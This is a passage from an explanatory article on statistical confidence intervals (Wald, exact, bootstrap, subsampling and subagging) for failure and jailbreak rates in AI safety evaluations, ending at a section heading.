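# Subsampling-based confidence intervals for failure rates in AI safety evaluations

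## Failure rates, confidence intervals and coverage

An AI safety evaluation runs a model on a set of test cases, called items, and counts how often the model does something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon or giving in to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the model's safety training). Each item is scored as a failure or not, and if k of the n items are failures, the evaluation reports a failure rate of k/n. Another set of n items would usually give a somewhat different rate, so the evaluation also needs to report its uncertainty, usually as a confidence interval, which is a range computed from the data that is meant to contain the true rate.

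Subsampling is one way to compute a confidence interval for a failure rate. It recalculates the rate on many smaller sets of items, drawn without replacement from the original data, and uses the spread of the results to form the interval. Subagging (short for subsample aggregating) draws the same kind of smaller sets but averages a statistic over them. Both are general statistical methods. The reliability of a subsampled interval depends on how many failures there are and how the items were selected.

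### The rate and the estimand

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts of an evaluation. It tested whether assistants with long-term memory let stored facts about a user intrude on unrelated conversations. Each of its 200 items for this problem consisted of a set of memories and a query. A second model, the judge, scored every response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%.

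Many safety evaluations find few failures. Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 prompts and gets three harmful responses. The failure rate, written p, is the probability that the model fails on a prompt. The tester can't observe p directly, so they estimate it with the observed share of failures, written p-hat, which is 3/1,000 = 0.3%.

The estimand is the exact quantity that an interval is meant to contain. There are at least two candidates here, the failure rate on these 1,000 prompts and the rate in the larger population they came from. Suppose first that 0.3% of prompts in the population always produce a harmful response and the rest never do. Three failures in 1,000 would be unsurprising, and running the list again would produce the same three. The tester would know the rate on the list exactly and be uncertain only about prompts outside it. Now suppose that every prompt has the same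 0.3% chance of producing a harmful response each time it is run. Three failures would be just as likely, but a second run would probably fail on different prompts, and even the rate on the list would remain uncertain. The tester can't distinguish these two cases from a single run.

The scoring procedure is part of the estimand too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which testers sent unchanged harmful requests to a model several times. The apparent success rate was 100% when testers checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. The number of attempts also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), the measured jailbreak rate rose as testers drew more responses per prompt. "The jailbreak rate" therefore does not fully define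 p until the tester has fixed the judge and the number of attempts.

The choice of prompts also limits what a confidence interval can describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its benchmarks of challenging prompts consist of deliberately hard cases, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. An interval around such a rate can describe failures on similarly hard cases, but not the failure rate ordinary users encounter, however many items the evaluation contains.

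### Independent draws and the binomial count

Most interval formulas assume that the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every item comes from the same population by the same random process, and "independent" means that drawing one item and seeing its result gives no information about the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this assumption to language model evaluations by treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions.

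The assumption allows items to differ in difficulty. Miller splits the score on an item into the item's own average, which differs from item to item, and random variation in the model's answer. The tester does not know in advance which item will be drawn, so the chance of a failure is the average over the population, which is p. This is why the two imagined populations above give the same distribution for the number of failures in a single run.

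Under i.i.d. draws, that number follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n items) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% will produce exactly three failures in 1,000 items only about 22% of the time. About 5% of the time it will produce none at all.

The standard error summarises this scatter. A single item, scored 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add, so the count has variance np(1 − p), and the share, which is the count divided by n, has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that. Since p is unknown, the tester puts the estimate in its place:

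SE = √(p-hat × (1 − p-hat) / n).

For three failures in 1,000 this comes to 0.17 percentage points, more than half the size of the estimate itself.

### The Wald interval and the exact interval

The simplest interval uses the normal distribution, the bell curve. When the expected number of failures is large, p-hat is approximately normal around p, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. That gives the Wald interval,

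p-hat ± 1.96 × SE,

which is also the 95% interval that Miller recommends for evaluations with many questions. In the running example it extends from −0.04% to 0.64%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the negative limit is a symptom of a poor approximation. With about three expected failures the binomial distribution is lopsided: the count cannot fall below zero but has a long tail upwards. The Wald interval is symmetric all the same, and its width depends on a standard error that is itself a guess from three events.

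The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, does not rely on the bell curve. It includes every value of p except those that would make the observed count too surprising. For three failures in 1,000, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to about 0.87%. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which three *or more* would have that probability. The interval extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. A developer could use the Wald interval to support a claim that the true rate is under 0.7%, but could not use the exact interval to do so.

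### What the 95% refers to

The nominal level of a 95% confidence interval is 95%, the intended share of repeated evaluations, each with freshly drawn items, in which the interval contains the estimand. Coverage is the actual share. A method whose coverage is below its nominal level makes estimates look more certain than they are.

Coverage is a property of the procedure. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and many testers each draw their own 1,000 items. Their failure counts will differ, and so will their intervals. The table shows four possible results.

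| Failures in 1,000 | Probability if p = 0.5% | Wald interval | Contains 0.5%? | Exact interval | Contains 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4% | −0.08% to 0.48% | no | 0.02% to 0.72% | yes |
| 3 | 14.0% | −0.04% to 0.64% | yes | 0.06% to 0.87% | yes |
| 5 | 17.6% | 0.06% to 0.94% | yes | 0.16% to 1.16% | yes |
| 11 | 0.8% | 0.45% to 1.75% | yes | 0.55% to 1.96% | no |

A tester who finds three failures gets an interval that contains the true rate p, but one who finds eleven and uses the exact method gets an interval that does not. They can't tell which case they are in because they don't know p. The first tester would be wrong to say that the range from 0.06% to 0.87% has a 95% chance of containing p, because p is fixed, and so is the range once the data are in. The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval containing p across all the testers.

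That frequency is a sum of binomial probabilities. At p = 0.5%, the Wald interval contains the true rate when the count is between 3 and 11, which happens 87.1% of the time. The exact interval contains it for counts from 1 to 10, or 98.0% of the time. The Wald interval therefore misses the true rate about 13% of the time, compared with the nominal 5%, and nearly all of those misses occur when testers find two or fewer failures and conclude that the model is safer than it is.

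If the binomial model holds, the exact interval's coverage cannot fall below 95%. The interval misses the true p only when the count is so far into one tail that, under p, a count at least that extreme has a probability of at most 2.5%. With two tails, the total chance of a miss is at most 5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the two tail probabilities rarely add up to exactly 5%, which is why coverage here is 98%. Guaranteeing at least 95% coverage makes the interval wider.

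### Drawing with and without replacement

Both intervals rely on a formula for the scatter of p-hat. Resampling methods estimate the scatter from the data instead. The best known, the bootstrap, draws n items with replacement from the n observed ones, so one item can appear several times in a resample and another not at all. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a software framework for large evaluations, describes the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap. The program draws perhaps 1,000 resamples, calculates the metric on each, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of the interval.

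The bootstrap adds little for a plain failure rate. In the running example, the number of failures in a resample is binomial with n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.3%, so its spread only reproduces the standard error above. The percentile interval runs from 0% to 0.7%. Its lower limit is zero because about 5% of the resamples contain none of the three failures, even though observing those failures rules out a true rate of zero. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for averages over many questions and would keep it for complicated estimators or sampling schemes.

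Subsampling draws b different items from the original n, *without* replacement. The subsample size b must be smaller than n, because drawing all 1,000 items would return the original data every time. If the original items are i.i.d. draws from a population, then so are the items in a randomly chosen subsample, whereas the items in a bootstrap resample are drawn from the observed list. Estimates from 100 items vary more than estimates from 1,000, so the spread of the subsample estimates must be rescaled before it can give an interval for the full evaluation.

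The word "subsample" is also used more loosely. Miller writes of running an evaluation on a "random subsample" of its questions, which means running one shorter test without building a confidence interval from many subsamples.

### How evaluations in 2026 report uncertainty

Practice varies a good deal, even within one document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on the model's testing, includes a table of the share of harmful requests that models answered harmlessly. Without a system prompt, the share was 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% (± 0.16%) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The captions do not give the method behind the ±. If each were 1.96 binomial standard errors, the two figures would imply about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and about 53,000 from Opus 5, but the table gives no counts to check this against.

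Like the Wald interval, the ± can include impossible rates when the result is near 0% or 100%. Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child safety is 99.90% (± 0.15%), which extends past 100%. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a needless refusal rate of 0.01% (± 0.02%), which extends below zero. Neither card gives a ± for results of exactly 0% or 100%, although the rate is still uncertain after a test without failures. Other tables have no intervals, including one that gives Opus 5's refusal rate for malicious coding requests as 89.00%, from 61 prompts run ten times each.

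OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates in its table of static jailbreak tests, but again does not name the method it used. Mitra notes that many evaluation frameworks, by contrast, report only point estimates.

Research papers are usually more explicit about how they compute intervals. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) draws a band that extends 1.96 binomial standard errors, calculated for 400 responses, either side of each model's average rate. This is the Wald interval. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, uses the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of its test cases. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, reports Wilson intervals, which refine the Wald interval and work better near 0% and 100%.

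*The Great Pretender* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals, with n = 5,000 from 1,000 prompts run with five random seeds each. Miller warns against this kind of pooling because several answers to the same question are not independent draws. If a prompt that breaks the model once tends to break it again, the 5,000 results hold less information than results from 5,000 separate prompts would, and the interval is too narrow.

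None of these evaluations uses a subsampling interval, and a literature search on jailbreak rates found no published safety evaluation that does. The search found Wilson, exact, bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals, but no study of how often a subsampling interval would contain the true jailbreak rate. Arguments for or against using the method in safety testing therefore have to rest on general statistical theory, calculations like the one for p = 0.5% above, and tests with other kinds of evaluation data.

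## How a subsampling interval is built and why it works

To build a confidence interval for a failure rate, a tester needs to know how far p-hat tends to fall from p. For example, if p-hat exceeded p by more than 1.3 percentage points in only 2.5% of evaluations, subtracting 1.3 points from p-hat would give a suitable lower limit. But the tester has run only one evaluation of n items, and a single value of p-hat doesn't show how much p-hat varies between evaluations. Subsampling estimates that variation from smaller sets of b items within the same data.

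### The construction

Suppose a model fails on k = 200 of n = 2,000 items, so the observed failure rate p-hat is 10%, and the tester chooses subsamples of b = 200 items. Building the interval takes six steps.

1. Draw 200 of the 2,000 items without replacement and compute the failure rate among them. Repeat this for many subsamples.
2. Subtract the full-sample estimate, 10%, from each subsample's rate.
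3. Multiply each difference by √b, which is 14.1.
4. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results.
5. Divide both quantiles by √n, which is 44.7.
6. Subtract them from p-hat. The upper quantile gives the lower limit of the interval, and the lower quantile gives the upper limit.

In symbols, with q(a) for the a-quantile of √b × (p-hat_b − p-hat) over the subsamples, the interval runs

from p-hat − q(97.5%)/√n to p-hat − q(2.5%)/√n.

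There are about 10^281 different subsamples of this size, so a program normally draws a few hundred or a few thousand at random. A failure rate doesn't require these random draws, because the number of failures in a random subsample follows a known distribution, the hypergeometric. Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles here are 12 and 28 failures, or rates of 6% and 14%, which are 4 points either side of the full-sample estimate. Steps 3 and 5 together multiply those 4 points by √(200/2,000) = 0.316 to give 1.26 points, so the interval is 8.74% to 11.26%.

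The square roots adjust for sample size, because a rate estimated from 200 items varies about 3.2 times as widely as one from 2,000. The swap of quantiles in step 6 is easy to get wrong. It is needed because a high upper quantile means that estimates can overshoot the true rate by a lot, so the true rate may be well below p-hat.

Every subsample reuses the stored scores, so the model doesn't have to be run again. Geyer (2006) implements steps 2 to 6 in three lines of code in *5601 Notes*, a handout for a statistics course. A common variant takes the 95% quantile of the absolute differences and extends the interval equally far on both sides. In this example it gives the same limits.

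### The theorem

Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, showed that the procedure works for a very wide class of statistics. Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, proved a version that also allows the tester to choose b after looking at the data. It concerns any quantity θ with an estimate θ-hat whose error shrinks at a known rate τ_n. For a failure rate, θ is p and τ_n is √n. The conditions are:

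- The data are i.i.d. draws from one fixed distribution.
- As n grows, the distribution of the rescaled error τ_n(θ-hat − θ) settles down to some limit law, and that limit is continuous, meaning that no single value has positive probability.
- The subsample size b grows without bound, while b/n and τ_b/τ_n both go to zero.

Coverage then converges to the nominal level. The tester needs to know only that a limiting distribution exists, not what it is. For a failure rate p that is fixed and strictly between 0 and 1, √n(p-hat − p) approaches a normal distribution with variance p(1 − p) by the central limit theorem.

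If the data determine b, its value must fall between two bounds with probability approaching one as n grows. The lower bound must grow without limit, and the upper bound must become negligible relative to n. The number of values of b in this range is also limited, but the limit is loose enough to permit most practical rules.

Because the first condition holds the distribution fixed, the theorem shows that coverage approaches 95% for each distribution, but it doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for every distribution. A tester with 2,000 items can't conclude from it that the interval works equally well at p = 10% and p = 0.1%. *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* (2012) gives conditions under which the convergence holds for a whole family of distributions at once. One condition is that every limit the rescaled errors can approach within the family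 is continuous, and failure rates that shrink towards zero as n grows violate this.

### Why it works

The proof has three parts. The first uses the fact that a random subsample of i.i.d. items is itself an i.i.d. sample from the population. If the tester knew p, they could compute each subsample's rescaled error √b(p-hat_b − p), which has exactly the same distribution as the rescaled error of a 200-item evaluation. By the second condition of the theorem, that distribution is close to the one for 2,000 items when both sample sizes are large.

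The second part concerns the collection of subsamples. They overlap heavily, so they are not independent of one another, and it isn't obvious that their observed distribution should be close to the true one. Let U(x) be the fraction of all subsamples whose rescaled error is at most x, and J_b(x) the true probability of that event. U(x) is a U-statistic, an average of some function over all subsets of a given size, and Hoeffding's inequality for U-statistics gives

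P(|U(x) − J_b(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2⌊n/b⌋t²),

where ⌊n/b⌋ is n/b rounded down. The reason for this exponent is that a tester could shuffle the items and cut them into ⌊n/b⌋ separate blocks of b. The blocks would be independent, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality would apply to the fraction of blocks with an error of at most x. U(x) is the average of that fraction over all possible shuffles, and the averaging leaves the bound intact. As n/b grows, the bound goes to zero.

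The example has only ten separate blocks, so the bound on the probability that U(x) is off by 0.1 or more is 1.64, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% with b = 200 would take 37,000 items. The inequality is enough to prove convergence, but it gives no useful guarantee for an evaluation of the usual size.

The third part accounts for the tester subtracting p-hat in step 2 instead of the unknown p. This shifts every rescaled difference by √b(p-hat − p), which equals √(b/n) times the rescaled error of the full sample. Since b/n goes to zero, so does the shift. Finally, Politis and colleagues show that the fraction the tester can compute lies between U(x − ε) and U(x + ε) for a small ε.

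At b/n = 0.1 the shift is not small. Its standard deviation is 0.316 times that of the rescaled error itself.

### What the bootstrap needs in addition

Geyer describes both subsampling and the bootstrap as wrong, because the right method would be to draw many samples of size n from the true distribution. Subsampling uses samples smaller than n, and the bootstrap draws from the observed list instead of the true distribution. The bootstrap therefore works only if the statistic's behaviour changes smoothly as the observed list approaches the true distribution. Subsampling doesn't need this condition because it never replaces the true distribution with an estimate.

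The standard example is the maximum of uniform draws. Suppose n measurements are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper bound θ, and the largest, θ-hat, is used to estimate θ. The probability that θ-hat falls short of θ by more than x/n is (1 − x/(nθ))^n, which approaches e^(−x/θ) as n grows. The rescaled error n(θ − θ-hat) therefore has a continuous limiting distribution, the exponential, and τ_n is n instead of √n.

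A bootstrap resample contains the largest observation with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. When it does, the resample's maximum equals the original maximum, so the apparent error is exactly zero. The bootstrap distribution therefore puts about 63% of its probability on zero error, where the true distribution has no point mass, and this share does not shrink toward zero as n grows. A subsample of size b contains the largest observation with probability b/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but at b/n = 0.1 the subsampling distribution still puts 10% of its probability on zero error.

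Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, simulated the mirror image of this problem, a lower confidence bound based on the minimum of a sample. At a nominal level of 90%, the ordinary bootstrap had 75% coverage with 50, 100 and 400 observations. Drawing resamples of only 80 from the 400 observations, with replacement, raised coverage to 86%. Smaller resamples therefore recovered much of the lost coverage, even when drawn with replacement. The failure is also specific to the standard form of the bootstrap, since Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, had shown that valid intervals for an endpoint can be constructed from bootstrap samples or random subsamples in some situations.

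A failure rate is an average, and the bootstrap works for averages. Subsampling works in more cases than the bootstrap, but that doesn't help with a plain rate that has a reasonable number of failures.

### Correcting for sampling without replacement

The interval from 8.74% to 11.26% is slightly too narrow. A subsample is part of the full sample, so its rate tends to be closer to p-hat than to p. For i.i.d. items the variances can be written out exactly:

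variance of (p-hat_b − p) = variance of (p-hat_b − p-hat) + variance of (p-hat − p)

p(1 − p)/b = p(1 − p)(1/b − 1/n) + p(1 − p)/n.

The tester needs the variance on the left but observes only the first term on the right, which is 1 − b/n times as large. With b/n = 0.1, the observed variance is 10% too small and the interval is about 5% too narrow. Survey statisticians call this factor the finite-population correction because it appears when sampling without replacement from a finite population.

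The remedy is to divide the quantiles by √(1 − b/n). Bertail and Politis, in *Extrapolation of Subsampling Distribution Estimators*, do this by replacing √b in step 3 with √(b/(1 − b/n)). They point out that the change has no effect in the limit, where b/n is zero, but makes a large difference to accuracy at finite sample sizes.

Politis and colleagues propose a different modification, which divides the quantiles by √n − √b instead of √n. If u is the 97.5% quantile of √b(p-hat_b − p), the scaled subsample error around the unknown p, and c is the same quantile after centring at p-hat, then u = c + √b(p-hat − p). Substituting this into √n(p-hat − p) ≤ u gives (√n − √b)(p-hat − p) ≤ c, which no longer contains u. The modification removes the need for τ_b/τ_n to go to zero, which can help with statistics whose errors shrink very slowly. A failure rate already meets that condition whenever b/n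 goes to zero, because √b/√n then goes to zero too.

The table compares the three versions for 200 failures in 2,000 items. It uses the normal approximation, which treats the number of failures as continuous. The coverage figures are for a true failure rate near 10%.

| Version | Quantiles divided by | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | √n | 8.75% to 11.25% | 93.7% |
| Corrected | √n × √(1 − b/n) | 8.68% to 11.32% | 95.0% |
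| 2001 variant | √n − √b | 8.18% to 11.82% | 99.3% |

With 2,000 items, the 2001 variant gives an interval almost 40% wider than the corrected one because its derivation treats u as a constant. But u is constant only in the limit, and at this sample size it varies with the data. If p-hat happens to be too high, the subsample rates are too high as well, so u rises and the inequality is easier to satisfy than it should be.

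Bickel and colleagues found in simulations that the plain version's intervals contain the true value too rarely. They built nominal 90% intervals for the square root of a mean, subsampling with and without replacement, using 500 simulated data sets per setting. Without replacement, coverage was 82% for subsamples of 16 from 50 observations, 86% for 16 from 100, and 88% for 40 from 400. With replacement, it was 88%, 88% and 90%. Shrinking a normal 90% interval by the finite-population factor alone would give coverage of 83%, 87% and 88%, so the factor accounts for nearly all of the undercoverage without replacement.

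### Choosing the subsample size

The theorem requires b to be large and b/n to be small, which leaves a wide choice of b at n = 2,000. *Choice of the Block Size* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 1999) acknowledges that these two conditions give little guidance for a finite sample and that the best b depends on what the subsampling is for.

The table shows how much a large b worsens the interval for a failure rate. It again uses the normal approximation for n = 2,000 and p near 10%.

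| b | Average failures per subsample | Coverage, plain | Coverage, 2001 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 20 | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 50 | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 83.4% | over 99.9% |

The normal approximation is poor at b = 20, even though the plain version appears to do best with the smallest subsamples. Each failure in a subsample of 20 items changes its rate by 5 percentage points. The 2.5% quantile is zero failures, which is 10 points below p-hat, and the 97.5% quantile is five failures, which is 15 points above. Multiplying these differences by √(20/2,000) = 0.1 and subtracting them from p-hat gives an interval of 8.5% to 11.0%. This interval extends further below the estimate than above it, while the exact binomial interval, 8.72% to 11.40%, extends further above. The upper limit of the subsampling interval is only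 1.5 standard errors above the estimate, so the interval would too often miss a true rate higher than p-hat.

The corrected interval is much less sensitive to the choice of b. The factor 1 − b/n cancels the effect of b on the width, so b matters only through the coarseness of the failure counts. Any b that puts a few dozen failures in a typical subsample gives nearly the same interval.

For statistics without such a formula, Politis and colleagues suggest looking for a range of b in which the interval hardly changes. Their algorithm computes the interval for every b between two limits, measures how much the endpoints vary across the two or three neighbouring values on each side, and picks the b with the least variation. They tested it on the mean of 250 observations from a time series, using blocks of consecutive values as subsamples. In the series with the weakest dependence and normal errors,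 coverage of the nominal 95% interval fell from 93% with b fixed at 4 to 89% with b fixed at 32, and the algorithm achieved 93%. With stronger dependence, it did about as well as the best fixed b, which a tester would not know in advance. The simulation did not include independent observations or counts of rare failures.

### Slower convergence for averages

Even with a good choice of b, subsampling approximates the distribution of an average less accurately than simpler methods. Bertail and Politis examine the mean divided by its estimated standard error. The normal approximation ignores skewness, and its error is of order 1/√n. The subsampling distribution includes skewness, but for a sample of size b instead of n, so its error is of order 1/√b. With n = 2,000 and b = 200, these errors are 0.022 and 0.071, ignoring constants. The ordinary bootstrap reproduces the skewness at the correct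 sample size, and its error is of order 1/n, or 0.0005.

Omitting the finite-population correction adds a second error, of order b/n. A larger b reduces the first error and increases the second. The two balance when b is proportional to n^(2/3), about 160 items here, and the total error then shrinks only as fast as n^(−1/3). Bickel and colleagues also show that when the ordinary bootstrap works, the efficiency of resampling fewer than n observations, relative to the bootstrap, typically falls to zero as n grows.

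Extrapolation can recover some of the lost accuracy. The tester computes corrected subsampling distributions for two values of b and combines them with weights that make the skewness term match that of a sample of size n. According to Bertail and Politis, the best choice is to make both values proportional to n^(2/3). This gives an error of order n^(−2/3), which is better than the normal approximation but still worse than the bootstrap.

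These rates are less relevant to failure rates than they appear, because the expansions behind them assume that the data do not lie on a regular grid of values. Scores of 0 and 1 do lie on such a grid, and Bertail and Politis list grid-valued data among the problematic cases. Coverage for counts jumps up and down as p changes, and neither the bootstrap nor extrapolation removes those jumps.

### How many subsamples to draw

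The theorem is stated for all possible subsamples, and the usual argument for using M of them chosen at random requires M to grow without bound. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) shows that a small fixed number of subsamples gives valid coverage if the tester chooses the cut-offs carefully. For a two-sided interval with nominal level 1 − α, the minimum is 2/α − 1 subsamples, which is 39 for a 95% interval.

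Suppose, for example, that there are 39 subsamples, and that their 39 rescaled differences and the rescaled error of the full sample were 40 independent draws from one continuous distribution. The full-sample error would then be equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks, so it would have a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of being the smallest and the same chance of being the largest. An interval that uses the smallest and largest of the 39 differences as its quantiles would therefore have exactly 95% coverage.

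In reality the 40 values do not come from one distribution, and the paper's bound measures what that costs. Let F be the share of the subsampling distribution, given the data, that lies at or below the true full-sample error. If subsampling were perfect, F would be uniform between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the largest gap, over all ranges of values, between the probability that F falls in the range and the range's length. For every sample size,

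|coverage − ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(M + 1)| ≤ Δ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The fraction equals 95% when M = 39. Δ does not depend on M, so drawing more subsamples can't reduce it.

This bound holds for finite samples, but a tester can't use it as a guarantee because Δ depends on the unknown distribution. A tester can, however, calculate Δ for an assumed distribution. With n = 2,000, b = 200 and a true rate of 10%, Δ for the plain version is about 2.5 points under the normal approximation, entirely because the subsamples vary too little. Coverage would then be at least 92.5%, consistent with the 93.7% above. Whole-number counts make Δ larger, since almost 10% of all subsamples have exactly 20 failures.

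Paul and Kuchibhotla also tested the method on the maximum of 100 uniform draws, using subsamples of about 22 draws and a nominal level of 90%. Their modified interval requires at least 19 subsamples at that level, and it reached 90% coverage with 19 or more. The usual interval's coverage was below 90% with few subsamples and reached 90% only as their number increased.

They warn against taking this as advice to use the minimum. With few subsamples, the interval is wider on average and depends more on which ones the program happens to draw. The largest of 39 normal draws averages about 2.15 standard deviations, compared with the 1.96 that a very large number of subsamples would give, so a 95% interval from 39 subsamples is roughly 10% wider than necessary. For a failure rate, each subsample takes a fraction of a millisecond, so there is no reason to use so few.

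### Cheap subsampling

Fewer subsamples are useful when each one requires fitting a slow statistical model. Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, a paper first posted in 2025, developed an interval for such cases. It replaces the quantiles with a standard deviation:

estimate ± t × √(b/(n − b)) × S.

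S is the root-mean-square difference between the M subsample estimates and the full estimate, and t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with M degrees of freedom. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, which accounts for the error in S when M is small. The factor √(b/(n − b)) rescales S from sample size b to n and applies the finite-population correction.

Assuming that the estimate is approximately normal allows the method to use much larger subsamples. The ratio b/n only has to stay below some constant less than one, rather than go to zero. Ohlendorff and colleagues recommend subsamples of about 63% of the data for large data sets. At that size, the plain quantile interval would cover the true value only about 77% of the time.

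The paper tests the method on an estimate of the risk of a medical event under sustained treatment, with 2,000 simulated data sets in each setting. Sample sizes ranged from 250 to 8,000, and each subsample contained 50% to 90% of the data. From n = 1,000 upwards, coverage of the nominal 95% interval stayed between 93.8% and 95.8%, even with only five subsamples. At n = 250 it was sometimes as low as 92.2%. The main drawback of using few subsamples was wider intervals. Compared with the standard large-sample interval, they were about 25% wider with five subsamples, 4 to 5% wider with 25 in the larger samples, and almost the same width with 500. The paper recommends at least 25 subsamples.

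A second simulation included cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly fits a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The bootstrap interval had poor coverage, which got worse with more resamples. A bootstrap resample contains duplicates, so copies of one observation can end up in both the training and the test part, which makes an overfitted model look better than it is. Subsamples contain no duplicates, and the subsampling interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

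### What subsampling offers for a plain failure rate

If the items are i.i.d. and the tester wants only the overall failure rate, the cheap subsampling interval reduces to a formula. The variance of a subsample's rate around p-hat is p-hat(1 − p-hat)/b × (n − b)/(n − 1). Multiplying by b/(n − b), as the method does, cancels the subsample size and leaves

p-hat(1 − p-hat)/(n − 1).

This is the squared standard error of the Wald interval with n − 1 in place of n. With many subsamples, the interval therefore nearly equals the Wald interval, and at n = 2,000 the two differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Using fewer subsamples adds random noise to the interval. The corrected quantile version also matches the Wald interval, except for differences caused by rounding counts.

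A tester with 200 failures in 2,000 independent items gets no better interval from subsampling. The Wald interval is nearly the same and takes one line of arithmetic, and the exact binomial interval has a coverage guarantee that no subsampling interval has. Such data are still useful for testing a subsampling program. If its interval is very different from the Wald interval, the program probably has an error in its rescaling.

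Subsampling is more useful when the reported number is not a simple average, such as the absolute gap between two models' failure rates. Bickel and colleagues show that the bootstrap is inconsistent for the absolute value of a mean when the true mean is zero, which here would mean that the two models fail equally often. The rescaled error still has a continuous limit, so the subsampling theorem applies. Even then, it is simpler to compute an ordinary interval for the signed difference and convert it into a range of absolute values, which Bickel and colleagues note is conservative in large samples.

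## Subagging: what averaging over subsamples changes

A subsampling interval is computed from the spread of the subsample estimates. Subagging keeps only their average and uses it as the new estimate, without measuring that estimate's uncertainty.

The method comes from machine learning. In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which fits a prediction model to many bootstrap resamples and averages the predictions. It worked especially well for decision trees, which predict through a series of yes/no splits of the data. Bühlmann's *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods* reports that Breiman's bagged classification trees made 20% to 47% fewer errors than single trees on seven problems.

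In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) explained why bagging improves predictions from decision trees. A tree splits data at hard thresholds, so a small change in the data can make a prediction jump from one value to another. Averaging over resamples smooths these jumps. Bühlmann and Yu also studied subagging, a variant that takes less computing and is easier to analyse. They aimed to stabilise predictions, not to build confidence intervals.

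Exact subagging averages a statistic over every possible subsample of b items. In practice, one approximates this average with M random subsamples, and Bühlmann suggests 50 or 100. M affects only the accuracy of the approximation, while b changes the quantity being approximated.

### Averaging failure rates

For a plain failure rate, subagging returns the rate the tester started with. Let x_i be 1 if item i is a failure and 0 otherwise. Of the C(n, b) possible subsamples, C(n − 1, b − 1) contain item i, which is a share of b/n. The average failure rate over all subsamples is therefore

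(1/b) × Σ x_i × (b/n) = (1/n) × Σ x_i = p-hat.

The subagged failure rate, averaged over all subsamples of size b, equals p-hat for any data set and any b, whether or not the items are independent. It therefore has the same variance and the same errors as p-hat. Bühlmann and Yu point out that bagging also leaves a mean unchanged. Averaging a limited number of random subsamples adds some computing noise to p-hat, so it is slightly worse than dividing k by n.

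### Two wrong standard errors

A tester can still go wrong by using the spread of the subsample rates as a standard error. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 1,000 items, and the tester computes the failure rate in each of 200 random subsamples of 100 items. The table shows three standard errors the tester might calculate, based on the expected spread of the subsample rates.

| Calculation | Standard error | Resulting 95% interval |
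|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the subsample rates | 1.62 points | −0.17% to 6.17% |
| That standard deviation divided by √200 | 0.11 points | 2.78% to 3.22% |
| That standard deviation times √(b/(n − b)) | 0.54 points | 1.94% to 4.06% |

Only the last is right. It agrees with the binomial standard error, √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000) = 0.54 points.

The 1.62-point value is three times too large because it describes rates from 100 items, while the evaluation has 1,000. Multiplying by √(b/(n − b)), as in the cheap subsampling interval, reduces it to a third.

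Dividing by √200 treats the subsamples as 200 separate evaluations, but they all reuse the same 1,000 scores. The resulting standard error of 0.11 points measures how far the average of 200 random subsamples tends to fall from the average of all possible subsamples, which is p-hat, not the distance from p-hat to p. If the true rate is near 3%, an interval built from it contains the true rate only about 32% of the time. Drawing more subsamples lowers the coverage further. With 20,000, the standard error would shrink to 0.01 points and the coverage to about 3%.

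*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake in a study of software that improves AI agents automatically. It estimates a low percentile of the improvement from 5,000 bootstrap resamples of at most 16 runs, and states that the resamples reduce computing error but don't add independent runs.

### Smoothing a pass/fail rule

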